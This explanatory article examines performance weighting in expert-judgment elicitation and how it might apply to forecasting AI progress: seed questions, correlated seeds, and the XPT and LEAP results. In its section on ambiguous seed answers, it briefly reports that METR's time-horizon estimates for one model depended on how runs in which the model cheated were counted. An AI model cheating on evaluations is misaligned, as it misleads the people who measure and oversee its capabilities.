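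Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to all 49 studies, it did better in 42. If each study were a coin toss, at least that many successes would occur about twice in ten million tries. The size of the advantage is more modest. In the 33 studies, the typical ratio was 3.4 on the seed questions that set the weights and 1.4 on held-out seed questions. Across all 49, the held-out ratio was 1.6.

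The gain from performance weighting comes from narrower ranges. On held-out seeds, performance-weighted combinations had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, so equal weighting would win on calibration alone. (A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.) But in the 33 studies, performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative, which roughly means their 90% ranges were half as wide. A planner who finds a range of 2030 to 2090 too wide to use may accept slightly worse calibration for a range half as wide, but someone deciding how much safety margin to build in may not.

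The results also vary widely between studies. In a study of flight-crew errors, the held-out ratio was 7.5. In a study of the effectiveness of surgical procedures, performance weighting clearly beat equal weighting on the seeds that set the weights, but its held-out ratio was only 0.44. The quality of the best expert explains more of this variation than the number of experts or seeds. Across the 49 studies, the typical ratio was 2.1 where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 where it was below. Colson and Cooke suggest cross-validating within each study and considering equal weights when performance weighting does better only on the seeds that set the weights. That seems sensible, though the check is noisy with ten seeds.

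### Could the differences be luck?

The case for ignoring performance is strongest if experts are about equally good and their scores differ by chance. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis. To test it, they randomly reassign the panel's answers to each seed question among its members, so that each scrambled expert has a mixture of the panel's answers. They do this 1,000 times for each panel, scoring the scrambled experts each time.

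If two experts answer the same ten questions, one expert's 90% ranges might miss the truth on five questions while the other's never miss. If each miss were randomly reassigned to either expert with equal chance, the same person would get all five only 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, of the time. The original split would therefore be some evidence that one expert is worse than the other.

By luck alone, the real panel's average calibration score would be higher than 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It was higher in 20, which would happen by chance less than once in ten trillion tries. Cooke reports a similar result for the best expert on each panel in the magazine Resources. The real best expert outscored at least 70% of the shuffled best experts in 31 studies, compared with about 15 expected by luck.

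Cooke and colleagues estimate that the random expert hypothesis may still hold in about a fifth of panels. For each of the 49 panels, they calculate the share of shuffled versions that beat the real one, and these shares add up to 10.6. The true number of panels could be as high as 21, because a panel with no real differences between experts would add only about half to that total on average.

The test also can't distinguish a lasting difference in skill from one expert's bad day. An expert who was tired all morning, or who misunderstood what a 5% quantile is, would do badly on many seed questions. Shuffling would spread her errors around the panel, so the test would count the difference between her and the other experts as real. This matters mainly to anyone who wants to reuse her score next year, because if she answered the target questions that same morning, those answers probably suffered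 too.

Cooke and colleagues go further and argue that rejecting the random expert hypothesis also rejects the idea that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill while ten questions measure the difference so badly that the weights do more harm than good. The shuffling shows that experts differ in skill, but only cross-validation tests whether weighting them by measured performance improves forecasts.

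### How much closer the best guesses come

Many users want a single number, but the classical model doesn't weight experts by how close their medians are to the truth. Any improvement in the accuracy of medians is therefore a by-product.

In one of the 49 studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The actual number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533. The median of their averaged distributions was 286 with equal weights and 230 with performance weights. The 90% ranges differed more, at 1 to 4,769 with equal weights and 60 to 350 with performance weights.

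Cooke and colleagues made this comparison for nearly all the seeds, using the equal-weight average of medians as the benchmark. People sometimes quote improvements of 58%, 43% and 29%, which come from a draft by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*. The published article has different figures and gives no updated ratio for the 43% comparison.

| Best guess | Improvement, 2019 draft | Improvement, published | Reduction in typical error, published |
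|---|---|---|---|
| Average of medians, equal weights | benchmark | benchmark | benchmark |
| Average of medians, performance weights | 43% | – | – |
| Median of averaged distributions, equal weights | 29% | 46% | 32% |
| Median of averaged distributions, performance weights | 58% | 65% | 39% |

An improvement of 65% means that the benchmark's typical error is 1.65 times as large as the other method's, so switching from the benchmark cuts the error by 39% (1 − 1/1.65), not 65%.

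The ratio of the errors in the last two rows is 1.65/1.46, or 1.13, so performance weighting reduces the typical error by about 12% when the analyst is already averaging distributions. Most of the headline improvement comes from asking experts for distributions and averaging them, which requires no seed questions. The 12% is probably an overestimate, because the weights are calculated from the same seed questions used to test the forecasts.

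Some evidence that performance weighting helps comes from held-out seeds. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues of older studies, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million predictions. This is weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be, because the predictions come from splitting the seeds of 62 studies in every possible way. Each additional seed doubles the number of splits, so a few studies with many seeds dominate the total.

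Averaging the experts' medians also sets an easy benchmark to beat, since a single wild guess can ruin an average. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports that averaged medians in the 49 studies missed by a mean of 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for equal-weight distributions and 2.2 times for performance-weighted ones. A few very large errors drive the first figure, so counting large misses is more informative. The error was more than twice the true value for 112 of the averaged medians, 60 of the equal-weight forecasts and 48 of the performance-weighted ones. The published comparison leaves out the simplest remedy, taking the median of the experts' medians, as LEAP does. That median barely moves in response to one wild guess, and using it might close much of the gap.

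### The dispute over equal weights

The earliest cross-validation results were less favourable to Cooke's method. In 2008, Robert Clemen proposed removing one seed question at a time, setting the weights with the others and predicting the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of the 14 studies he looked at, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng applied the same approach to more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but no significant difference across 40.

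Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting, and used coin tosses to explain why. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combination gives heads 50%. Now remove one tail. On the remaining nine tosses the first expert looks four times better, so he gets four fifths of the weight, and the combination gives heads

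0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

The test then scores this combination on the missing tail, to which the combination gives only 32%. Likewise, if a head is removed, the combination gives heads only 32%. Removing any toss shifts weight towards the expert who was wrong about it, so over ten tosses the combination's likelihood falls to (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about 1%, of what it would have been with the original weights.

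The bias is real and isn't limited to Clemen's approach. Removing two tosses at a time has a similar effect, so Cooke's own tests may understate the value of performance weighting. But the example shows this bias only because one toss can change the weights from 1:1 to 4:1. If weights in real studies are that sensitive, they depend heavily on which questions the analyst happened to ask.

Cooke also disputes the calculations. In Cooke (2016), *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, he lists large differences between Lin and Cheng's scores and the published scores for the same studies. For a study on movable barriers, equal weighting scores 0.13 in both sets, but performance weighting is behind at 0.06 in Lin and Cheng's scores and ahead at 0.54 in the published ones. Cooke can explain some of the differences, such as those caused by old software, but not most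 of them. Only Eggstaff's cross-validation code has been checked thoroughly against the standard software. It needed corrections after publication, and Colson and Cooke used the corrected version. Most of the results favouring performance weighting come from Cooke and his co-authors, so a new analysis by someone outside the dispute would be useful.

The objection that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions is harder to answer. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, more of both than usual. Across the 560 ways to choose 13 of the 16 questions for training, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had all the weight under some choices and none under others. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation therefore supports the general method but not the particular weights in any one study. This limitation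 is important for a client who has commissioned one study and will act on its weights.

By Cooke's measure, the method does best when one expert gets all the weight, an outcome critics also dislike. The typical held-out ratio was 2.0 in these cases and 1.4 in the rest, presumably because the method concentrates weight when someone on the panel is very good. The client still takes a risk by relying on one person. If that expert has a blind spot on the target questions that the seed questions didn't reveal, nobody else's answers will reduce the resulting error.

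Bolger and Rowe made a broader case for equal weights in *Risk Analysis* in 2015. They doubted that unequal weights would bring much benefit, because it is difficult to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise in a subject. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, objected that they had not used the extensive public data on expert performance in their evaluation. The data do answer part of their argument, since calibration scores reflect real differences between experts, and weights based on them usually help on other seed questions. But Bolger and Rowe were asking about knowledge of the subject, while the calibration score measures how well experts state their uncertainty, and the example of the two rain forecasters shows that an expert can do well on one and not the other.

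Equal weighting is also much cheaper. Cooke and colleagues say the obstacles to their method are the time it takes to measure performance and the shortage of analysts who understand the statistics well enough to explain them to a client. In the 2018 ice-sheet study, agreeing on the best seed questions took longer than coming up with them. A team with a small budget would do well to elicit full distributions and average them first, and to add seed questions only if money remains.

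### From volcanoes to AI

The 49 panels estimated such things as volcanic hazards, sea-level rise, the cost of invasive species, antibiotic resistance, enrolment in child health insurance and food prices after Brexit. A few dealt with politics, including one on political violence. None was about AI or any other area of computing.

Skill at stating uncertainty may carry over from one subject to another, so weights based on one subject could still help with another. Colson and Cooke find support for this in a forecasting tournament on current events, where the Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters by their record and in effect gave zero weight to 98% of participants. The long time horizon of some AI forecasts is a bigger difficulty. Many seed questions, like the salmonella one, ask about a quantity that already exists but that the experts haven't seen. Even when the seeds ask about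 the future, cross-validation divides them at random, so the training and test questions come from the same sitting and usually resemble each other. The results show that weights from some seeds help with other seeds of the same kind, but not that they would still help with a question that resolves in 2045, after the technology has changed several times.

Evidence on whether experts' skill lasts would have to come from panels that forecast repeatedly over many years. The best candidate is the volcano observatory on Montserrat, where scientists used the classical model throughout an eruption that began in 1995. Colson and Cooke left it out of their analysis because the same experts served repeatedly, which breaks the assumption that panels are independent, but a study of lasting skill needs that overlap.

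Analysts also cannot apply the method to existing surveys of AI researchers, because those surveys had no seed questions. Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by sending a questionnaire to a large group and hoping for enough replies.

Finally, weighting can't correct an error that the whole panel shares. Cooke checked where the true answers fell in each expert's distributions, using 40 panels with at least ten experts and ten seed questions. These positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts, so when one expert's median was too high, her colleagues' medians tended to be too high. If every member of an AI panel expects progress to be slower than it turns out to be, performance weighting can give the most weight to the member who is least wrong, but it can't produce a median earlier than the earliest one on the panel.

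## Choosing seed questions for an AI forecast

An analyst who wants to weight AI experts by performance has few examples to follow. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) lists 45 older panels, and the closest in subject is on information security. The analyst would have to write her own seed questions, and the weights could depend heavily on which ones she chose.

### What makes a usable seed

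A seed question must come from the experts' own field, and its answer must be one that the experts don't yet know but the analyst will learn in time. The answer must also be a number, because experts respond with quantiles. The question should be similar in kind to the target question.

The rule that seed questions should come from the experts' own field is based on a 1988 study by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs. Experienced experts did much better than inexperienced ones on questions from their field, but about the same on other questions. A question about the population of Venice, which Colson and Cooke give as an example to avoid, therefore can't show which experts know the subject.

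Colson's (2016) training slides, *How to conduct a classical model study*, rank predictions in the experts' own field as the best seeds, followed by predictions in a neighbouring field and "retrodictions" in their own. Retrodictions are estimates of something that has already happened, and they work only if the experts can't look up the answer. In a study of breastfeeding and IQ, one seed question was the median duration of breastfeeding in a particular subgroup of an Indian health survey, which somebody had to calculate from the existing data.

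Keeping the answers to seed questions from the experts is harder in AI than in most fields. A researcher at OpenAI may already have seen the next model's test scores, and a colleague may decide whether the model is released before the question's deadline. The analyst could let insiders skip such questions, but this weakens the test for everyone. Cooke and Goossens usually score all experts as if they had answered only as many seed questions as the expert who answered the fewest, so if one insider skips three of ten, everyone is scored as if they had answered seven.

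The experts also need to know something relevant to the seed questions. Experts in a study of space debris were asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. They didn't know the yearly numbers and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. People also expect many quantities in AI to grow, and some of these would make equally bad seed questions.

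Whether a seed question is close enough to the target is a matter of judgement. In an interview in *Building on Foundations*, Nane and Hanea (2021) suggested to Cooke that seeds may not represent the target questions. He replied by asking whether the client would give equal weight on the target to an expert who was accurate and informative on the seeds and one who was wildly overconfident, in which case the seeds have failed.

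For the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a sensible client might well disregard how experts did on seed questions, because predicting six months of benchmark scores reveals little about who understands the 2040s. Cooke and Goossens accept that some problems have no suitable seeds, and advise the analyst to pursue another goal for these, such as a census of expert views. LEAP's question about when a model will reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks, for which the median expert's answer was 2030, is better suited to seeds because METR already publishes the same measure for current models.

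### Ten seeds and a timetable

The ten seeds below are for a panel that answers that target question in January 2027, and all of them should resolve by the end of June. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. Epoch AI is a research institute that estimates how much computation developers use to train their models. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.

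| | Seed question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best ARC-AGI-3 score on the Standard harness, 30 June | ARC Prize |
| 2 | Longest 80% time horizon of any model, 30 June | METR |
| 3 | Best score on the first LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) problem set released after the interviews | Benchmark's leaderboard |
| 4 | Most computation used to train any model released from February to June | Epoch AI's estimate on 30 June |
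| 5 | Most text per dollar from any model that at least matches the model in seed 10, 30 June | Developers' price lists and the study team's tests |
| 6 | Share of US firms using AI, last survey before 30 June | US Census Bureau |
| 7 | Nvidia's data-centre revenue, February to April | Company accounts |
| 8 | Paid driverless taxi trips in California, October to December 2026 | State regulator |
| 9 | Gap between the best closed and best open-weight models on the team's own tasks, 30 June | Study team |
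| 10 | Share of 200 unpublished software tasks completed by a named model already on sale | Study team |

Seed 2 follows the Great Lakes study, which asked about the same quantities in 2006 and 2025. Seed 5 asks for text per dollar instead of dollars per text, so that a higher answer means faster progress, as it does for most of the other seeds. If it asked for dollars per text, the true value would be above a consistently overcautious expert's estimate on most seeds but below it on this one, which would partly hide the expert's bias. The revenue seed uses Nvidia because listed companies publish accounts on a regular schedule, whereas OpenAI's revenue usually reaches the public through press reports.

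Where past data exist, the analyst should also include a simple extrapolation of each trend as an extra panel member. In one of the older studies, traders forecast the next morning's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange. The best of them scored 0.95 on calibration, but the traders' forecasts were no better than a historical average. AI experts could also score well by extending a published chart, and the client should know if they are doing only that.

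| When | Work |
|---|---|
| October to December 2026 | Write the targets and about 15 draft seeds, recruit six to ten experts, and try out the questions on an outside specialist |
| Early January 2027 | Publish the questions, the rules for settling them and the weighting rule |
| Late January | Train the experts and interview each about all seeds and targets |
| February | Publish an equal-weight forecast |
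| February to June | Record the answers to the seeds as they appear |
| July | Ask the target questions again, then score the experts and set the weights |
| August | Show the experts their results and publish the weighted forecast |

Cooke and Goossens estimate that most of their studies take one to three person-months. They limit each interview to half a day and warn that experts tire after two hours, so there is time for only a handful of target questions.

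Asking the target questions again in July departs from usual practice. AI forecasts go out of date quickly, whereas fish catches change slowly enough for a six-month-old forecast to be useful. The experts should give their new answers before they see their scores, so that nobody moves a forecast closer to the apparent winner's. If the client can't wait until August, the analyst could use only retrodictions and tests of existing models, such as seeds 8 and 10. That would save months but would mainly test the experts' knowledge of the present.

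### When the answer depends on who is counting

ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.) METR's estimates of the time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied even more. They were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

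A seed that asked only for "the best ARC-AGI-3 score" would have had two defensible answers, and the choice between them could change the experts' weights. Expert A, from the earlier example, had a calibration score of 0.83, but it would fall to 0.31 if a different harness moved one answer from just above her median to beyond her 95% quantile. Cooke told Nane and Hanea that removing a single seed typically changes an expert's score by a factor of two or three, and an ambiguous seed can change it by as much.

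The analyst should specify the harness, the treatment of cheating and the time of day when she will read the chart. She also needs a rule in case METR changes its method in April. The simplest rule is to cancel the seed question, which is one reason to ask a few more than ten. Somebody who has not seen the forecasts should decide whether to cancel, because an analyst who has seen them could change the experts' weights by choosing which questions to drop.

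Seed questions about training compute would probably cause the most trouble. Developers often keep the figure secret, so experts would be forecasting Epoch AI's estimate instead of the true value. An expert who was right about the compute a model used could still be scored as wrong if the estimate was different.

### Ten seeds that move together

The calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent, but clear rules don't make them so. One better training method could push all the benchmark scores above expectations within weeks. Cooke and Goossens describe a similar problem in a study of property investment, which used office rents in four Dutch cities over four quarters as its 16 seeds. Only four of the 16 answers were above the median of the equal-weight forecast.

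Correlated seed questions can distort an expert's calibration score. For example, a perfectly calibrated expert might answer ten seed questions in two independent groups of five, where the true answers within a group always fall in the same bin of her distributions. The score is then calculated as if there were ten independent pieces of evidence about her calibration, when there are only two.

She gets an acceptable score only if one group falls between her 5% quantile and her median and the other between her median and her 95% quantile. The chance of that is

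2 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 40.5%,

and her score is then 0.55. In every other case it is about 0.001 or lower. A perfect expert therefore falls below the usual 0.05 threshold about 60% of the time, when she should do so about 5% of the time.

Real seeds don't move in lockstep, but weaker links also distort the score. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated experts who were perfectly calibrated and found that the standard test rejected up to 68% of them at the 5% level. He also derives an effective number of seeds, meaning the number of independent seeds that would give the same amount of information. If every pair of seeds has the same correlation ρ, his formula for the usual 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles becomes

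N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)(0.271ρ + 0.214ρ² + 0.150ρ³ + …)].

The correlation here is between where the true answers fall in the expert's distributions. It reflects shared surprises, so two measures that both rise exactly as expected don't add to it.

If all ten seeds were benchmark scores with a correlation of 0.6, the first three terms would give 10/3.45, or 2.9 effective seeds. A rough correction replaces 10 with 2.9 in the test statistic. This raises the score of the overconfident expert B from 0.006 to 0.31 and A's from 0.83 to 0.97, so A's share of the weight falls from 98% to 58%. These figures are approximate, but the evidence clearly no longer justifies ignoring B.

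The mixed set in the table should do better. If the three benchmark seeds had a correlation of 0.7 with each other and every other pair had a correlation of 0.2, the ten seeds would be worth about 5.7 independent ones. These correlations are guesses, but the gain from variety is large. Adding more benchmarks would help much less, because Calleo shows that the effective number cannot exceed 3.684 divided by the smallest correlation in the set. With a minimum correlation of 0.6, even a thousand seeds would be worth no more than about six independent ones.

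Even ten independent seeds often fail to identify a bad forecaster. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, considers an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. With ten seeds, this expert has a 54% chance of scoring below 0.05 and a 14% chance of outscoring someone who is perfectly calibrated. With five seeds, roughly equivalent to the mixed set, these chances are 36% and 24%.

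Analysts have sometimes corrected for links between seeds by hand. A Dutch study of flood defences had 47 seed measurements, but several came from each measuring station and the experts had given one answer per station. Cooke and Goossens therefore counted the 47 measurements as ten when comparing these experts with those in other studies. Calleo's method instead estimates the adjustment from the data. In three social-science studies, he finds that 18 to 21 seeds were equivalent to about 11 to 13 independent ones. He also warns that the results for individual experts depend on how the analyst models the links between seeds.

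The seeds most relevant to the target are likely to be the most closely correlated, so choosing unrelated seeds tends to mean choosing less relevant ones. The benchmark scores are linked by the pace of AI research, which is also what the target date mostly depends on. A question about driverless taxi trips in California is a useful independent test of how well someone states uncertainty, but it provides little evidence of who understands software agents.

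Repeating the study every six months would ease the problem, since each round would include new surprises about the pace of research. Two or three rounds of benchmark questions would probably provide better evidence than one round with 20 more benchmarks.

### Tests that run out, and changes of pace

A benchmark also becomes useless as a seed when models get close to full marks. If the best score is 97% when the interviews begin, an expert who expects a breakthrough and one who expects stagnation can both give a range of 97% to 100%. The analyst should check every benchmark with a maximum score just before the interviews and replace any that is nearly saturated. Time horizons have no formal maximum, but METR can't measure them reliably far beyond the length of the longest tasks it uses.

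A change in the pace of AI progress after experts have answered the seed questions is harder to deal with. Cooke's panels have often had to extrapolate too. In the flood study, the seed questions compared predicted and measured water levels about two metres above the baseline, while the target questions covered the same comparison above 3.5 metres. Someone who understands ordinary high water probably knows something useful about extreme floods, because the same physics applies to both.

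Accuracy on short-term seed questions does not guarantee accuracy on a longer-term question about AI. Between the seeds and the target date, developers could run short of electricity, governments could restrict large training runs, or AI systems could start doing most of the research themselves. An expert who did well in early 2027 by assuming that the recent trend would continue could be badly wrong about 2030. Six months of results would not distinguish her from a colleague who made the same short-term forecasts for better reasons.

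A partial remedy is to ask for forecasts of the same measure at several dates. The panel could forecast METR's 80% time horizon for June of 2027, 2028 and 2029, as well as the date on which it reaches eight hours. The analyst could then update the experts' weights each summer and check whether those who were most accurate six months ahead were also most accurate at 18 months. This would take years, but the client would have a usable forecast in the meantime.

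### LEAP's early outcomes

LEAP has already asked questions that could serve as seeds. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked experts to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 and at the end of 2030. The median forecasts were 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the median forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed.

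The result is less dramatic than it looks. The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 got its score on the set for the third quarter of 2025. Later models may score lower on later sets, although the institute says the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher. According to a note under the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the leading models at the time of the survey had solved one each, and three between them. The median forecast of 14% equals about two problems, so the panel was off by three, and a seed question needs a larger test than that.

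The median expert forecast that the best 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That forecast has not yet been exceeded, but METR's figure in May was only 18 minutes below it, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The question is also flawed as a seed because the survey stayed open for three days after METR's update, so anyone who answered in those days could have seen the new figure first. An analyst would have to exclude those answers or score them separately.

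Both outcomes suggest that the panel underestimated the pace of progress, and the institute found the same tendency on three other benchmarks in its 2022 tournament. But medians don't show how individual panelists would score. If two experts both had a median of 14%, one with a 95% quantile of 40% would have had the LiveCodeBench result inside her range, while one with a 95% quantile of 20% would have missed it. The panel's forecasts varied widely, with a quarter of superforecasters expecting a score of at least 60% by 2030, so there may be differences in performance that weights could reflect.

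LEAP could test this without recruiting anyone new. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth waves. The late 2025 wave also asked for 2026 figures on junior hiring at large technology companies, leading AI companies' value per employee and the capacity of the world's largest data centres. With the two benchmark questions, that makes five possible seeds whose outcomes have fairly different causes and are all due around the start of 2027. Five questions are too few to justify giving anyone 98% of the weight, but they would show whether the panelists who expected faster progress on benchmarks were also better at forecasting the rest of the industry.

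## Whether short-run accuracy shows who is right about the long run

If LEAP scores its panelists on 2026 outcomes, some will probably do much better than others. Giving those people more weight on milestones in the 2040s assumes that better near-term forecasters are also better long-term forecasters. Cooke's cross-validation can't test this, because its training and test questions resolve at about the same time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, since nobody can score forecasters on AGI itself. But it calls extrapolating from those track records to long-horizon questions an open problem.

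### What the premise requires

Short-run accuracy shows who is right about the long run only if differences in skill last for years and much the same skill matters for both kinds of forecast. The distant outcome must also be predictable enough for skill to make a difference, and the seed questions must measure skill more than luck.

Each condition weakens the link a little. Suppose half the variation in experts' seed scores reflects lasting skill and half is luck, and that short-run skill has a correlation of 0.5 with long-run skill. The correlation between seed scores and long-run skill is then

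√0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35.

An expert who scores one standard deviation above the panel's average on the seed questions should be about a third of a standard deviation above average on the distant question, though both inputs to this estimate are guesses. That justifies giving her forecast more weight than the average expert's, but not 98% of the total weight.

The best evidence for the premise comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting teams in a tournament on world events between 2011 and 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, superforecasters typically stayed in the top 2%, so their first-year results were not just luck. The best forecasters were more intelligent, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. They also benefited from training in probability and working in teams. A statistical model of such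 factors had a multiple correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it accounted for about 41% of the variation. Open-mindedness and a grasp of probability ought to help with long-run forecasts as well as short-run ones.

But the best forecasters also spent more time updating their forecasts, and that advantage probably doesn't transfer to long-run questions. Someone who follows the news and revises quickly can beat a panel on a question that resolves in nine months, but if a client needs her forecast for 2045 now, she has no news to react to yet. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, expect the most useful participants in tournaments on extreme risks to be "short-range belief updaters" and not people with a long view. They also cite earlier work by Tetlock in which forecasters who faced a long wait for feedback made bolder, more theory-driven predictions,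 so an expert who is careful on the seed questions could still be careless on the target question.

Short-run tests can also reward a forecasting habit that is harmful over decades. If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always predicts that it won't happen looks good over two years, when the chance is only 4%. Over 78 years, the chance that the event happens at least once rises to 79%.

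### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, partly to find out whether short-run accuracy correlates with any particular view of long-run risk. The 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, along with many shorter-run indicators.

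The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated and forecast again. Forecasting closed at the end of October, after a fourth stage. Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions resolving in 2024 and 2030, and for persuading others.

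Hardly anyone changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives their figures for extinction caused by AI as 3% for experts and 0.4% for superforecasters.

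*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely on questions where no result would embarrass them. There are also more mundane explanations. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week and teammates identified only by anonymous usernames. One commenter gave the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Four months of slow online comments is a fairly weak test of whether the two sides could persuade each other.

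### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. Three of the four AI questions were about the benchmarks MATH (contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

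| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results favour the experts on AI, but how strongly depends on how independent the results are. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would put the experts ahead by about 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models drove all four. If they amount to a single surprise, the fair figure is closer to the typical ratio for one question, about 3 to 1. The right figure is somewhere between the two.

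On climate technology, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

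Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group of XPT participants outperformed the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Short-run questions may therefore be more useful for identifying weak forecasters than for ranking strong ones.

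Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were easy for the algorithms because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which is far more than the gap between the groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm.

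### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute considers short-run accuracy so far to be limited evidence about whose long-run risk estimates are most credible.

This result doesn't settle the argument over AI risk. Nor does it show that short-run skill fails to transfer to long-run forecasts, because nobody knows yet who is accurate about 2100. The institute could only compare participants' short-run accuracy with their long-run estimates. If skill transferred perfectly and the right estimate lay near the middle of the panel's range, the best forecasters would cluster there while the worst were scattered on both sides, and the correlation between accuracy and the size of the estimate would be zero.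 Comparing how widely estimates vary among the most and least accurate participants would be a better test of that possibility.

The test was also fairly weak. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.15, and more if some people skipped questions. Luck in the short-run scores also makes any real link look weaker. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of up to 0.15/√0.3, or about 0.27, between skill and risk estimates could easily go undetected. Even 30% may be too high, because some questions barely separated participants' scores. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, forecasters who said 1% and 3% get almost the same score.

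A view on AI risk also depends on much more than the pace of progress. Someone might correctly predict both next year's benchmarks and the arrival of HLMI, but be wrong about whether HLMI is dangerous. Benchmark scores bear more directly on the dates of AI milestones than on human extinction, so the correlation with risk estimates may understate how useful seed questions could be for milestones. The XPT's 2030 questions will be a fairer test, though they cover only eight years. They include the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave the latter a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

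### Whether AI questions alone would settle it

Pooling questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices could hide a link within AI between short-run accuracy and long-run views. Comparing the two groups gives this some support, since experts did better on all four AI outcomes in the table and also gave the higher estimates of AI risk.

The pattern probably doesn't hold between individuals. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range. A commenter on the institute's announcement quotes a similar finding, that the most and least concerned participants agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two camps give the same answers about 2024, they will get the same scores whatever happens. An analyst would then learn very little from a purely AI-based test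 about which camp to trust on 2100.

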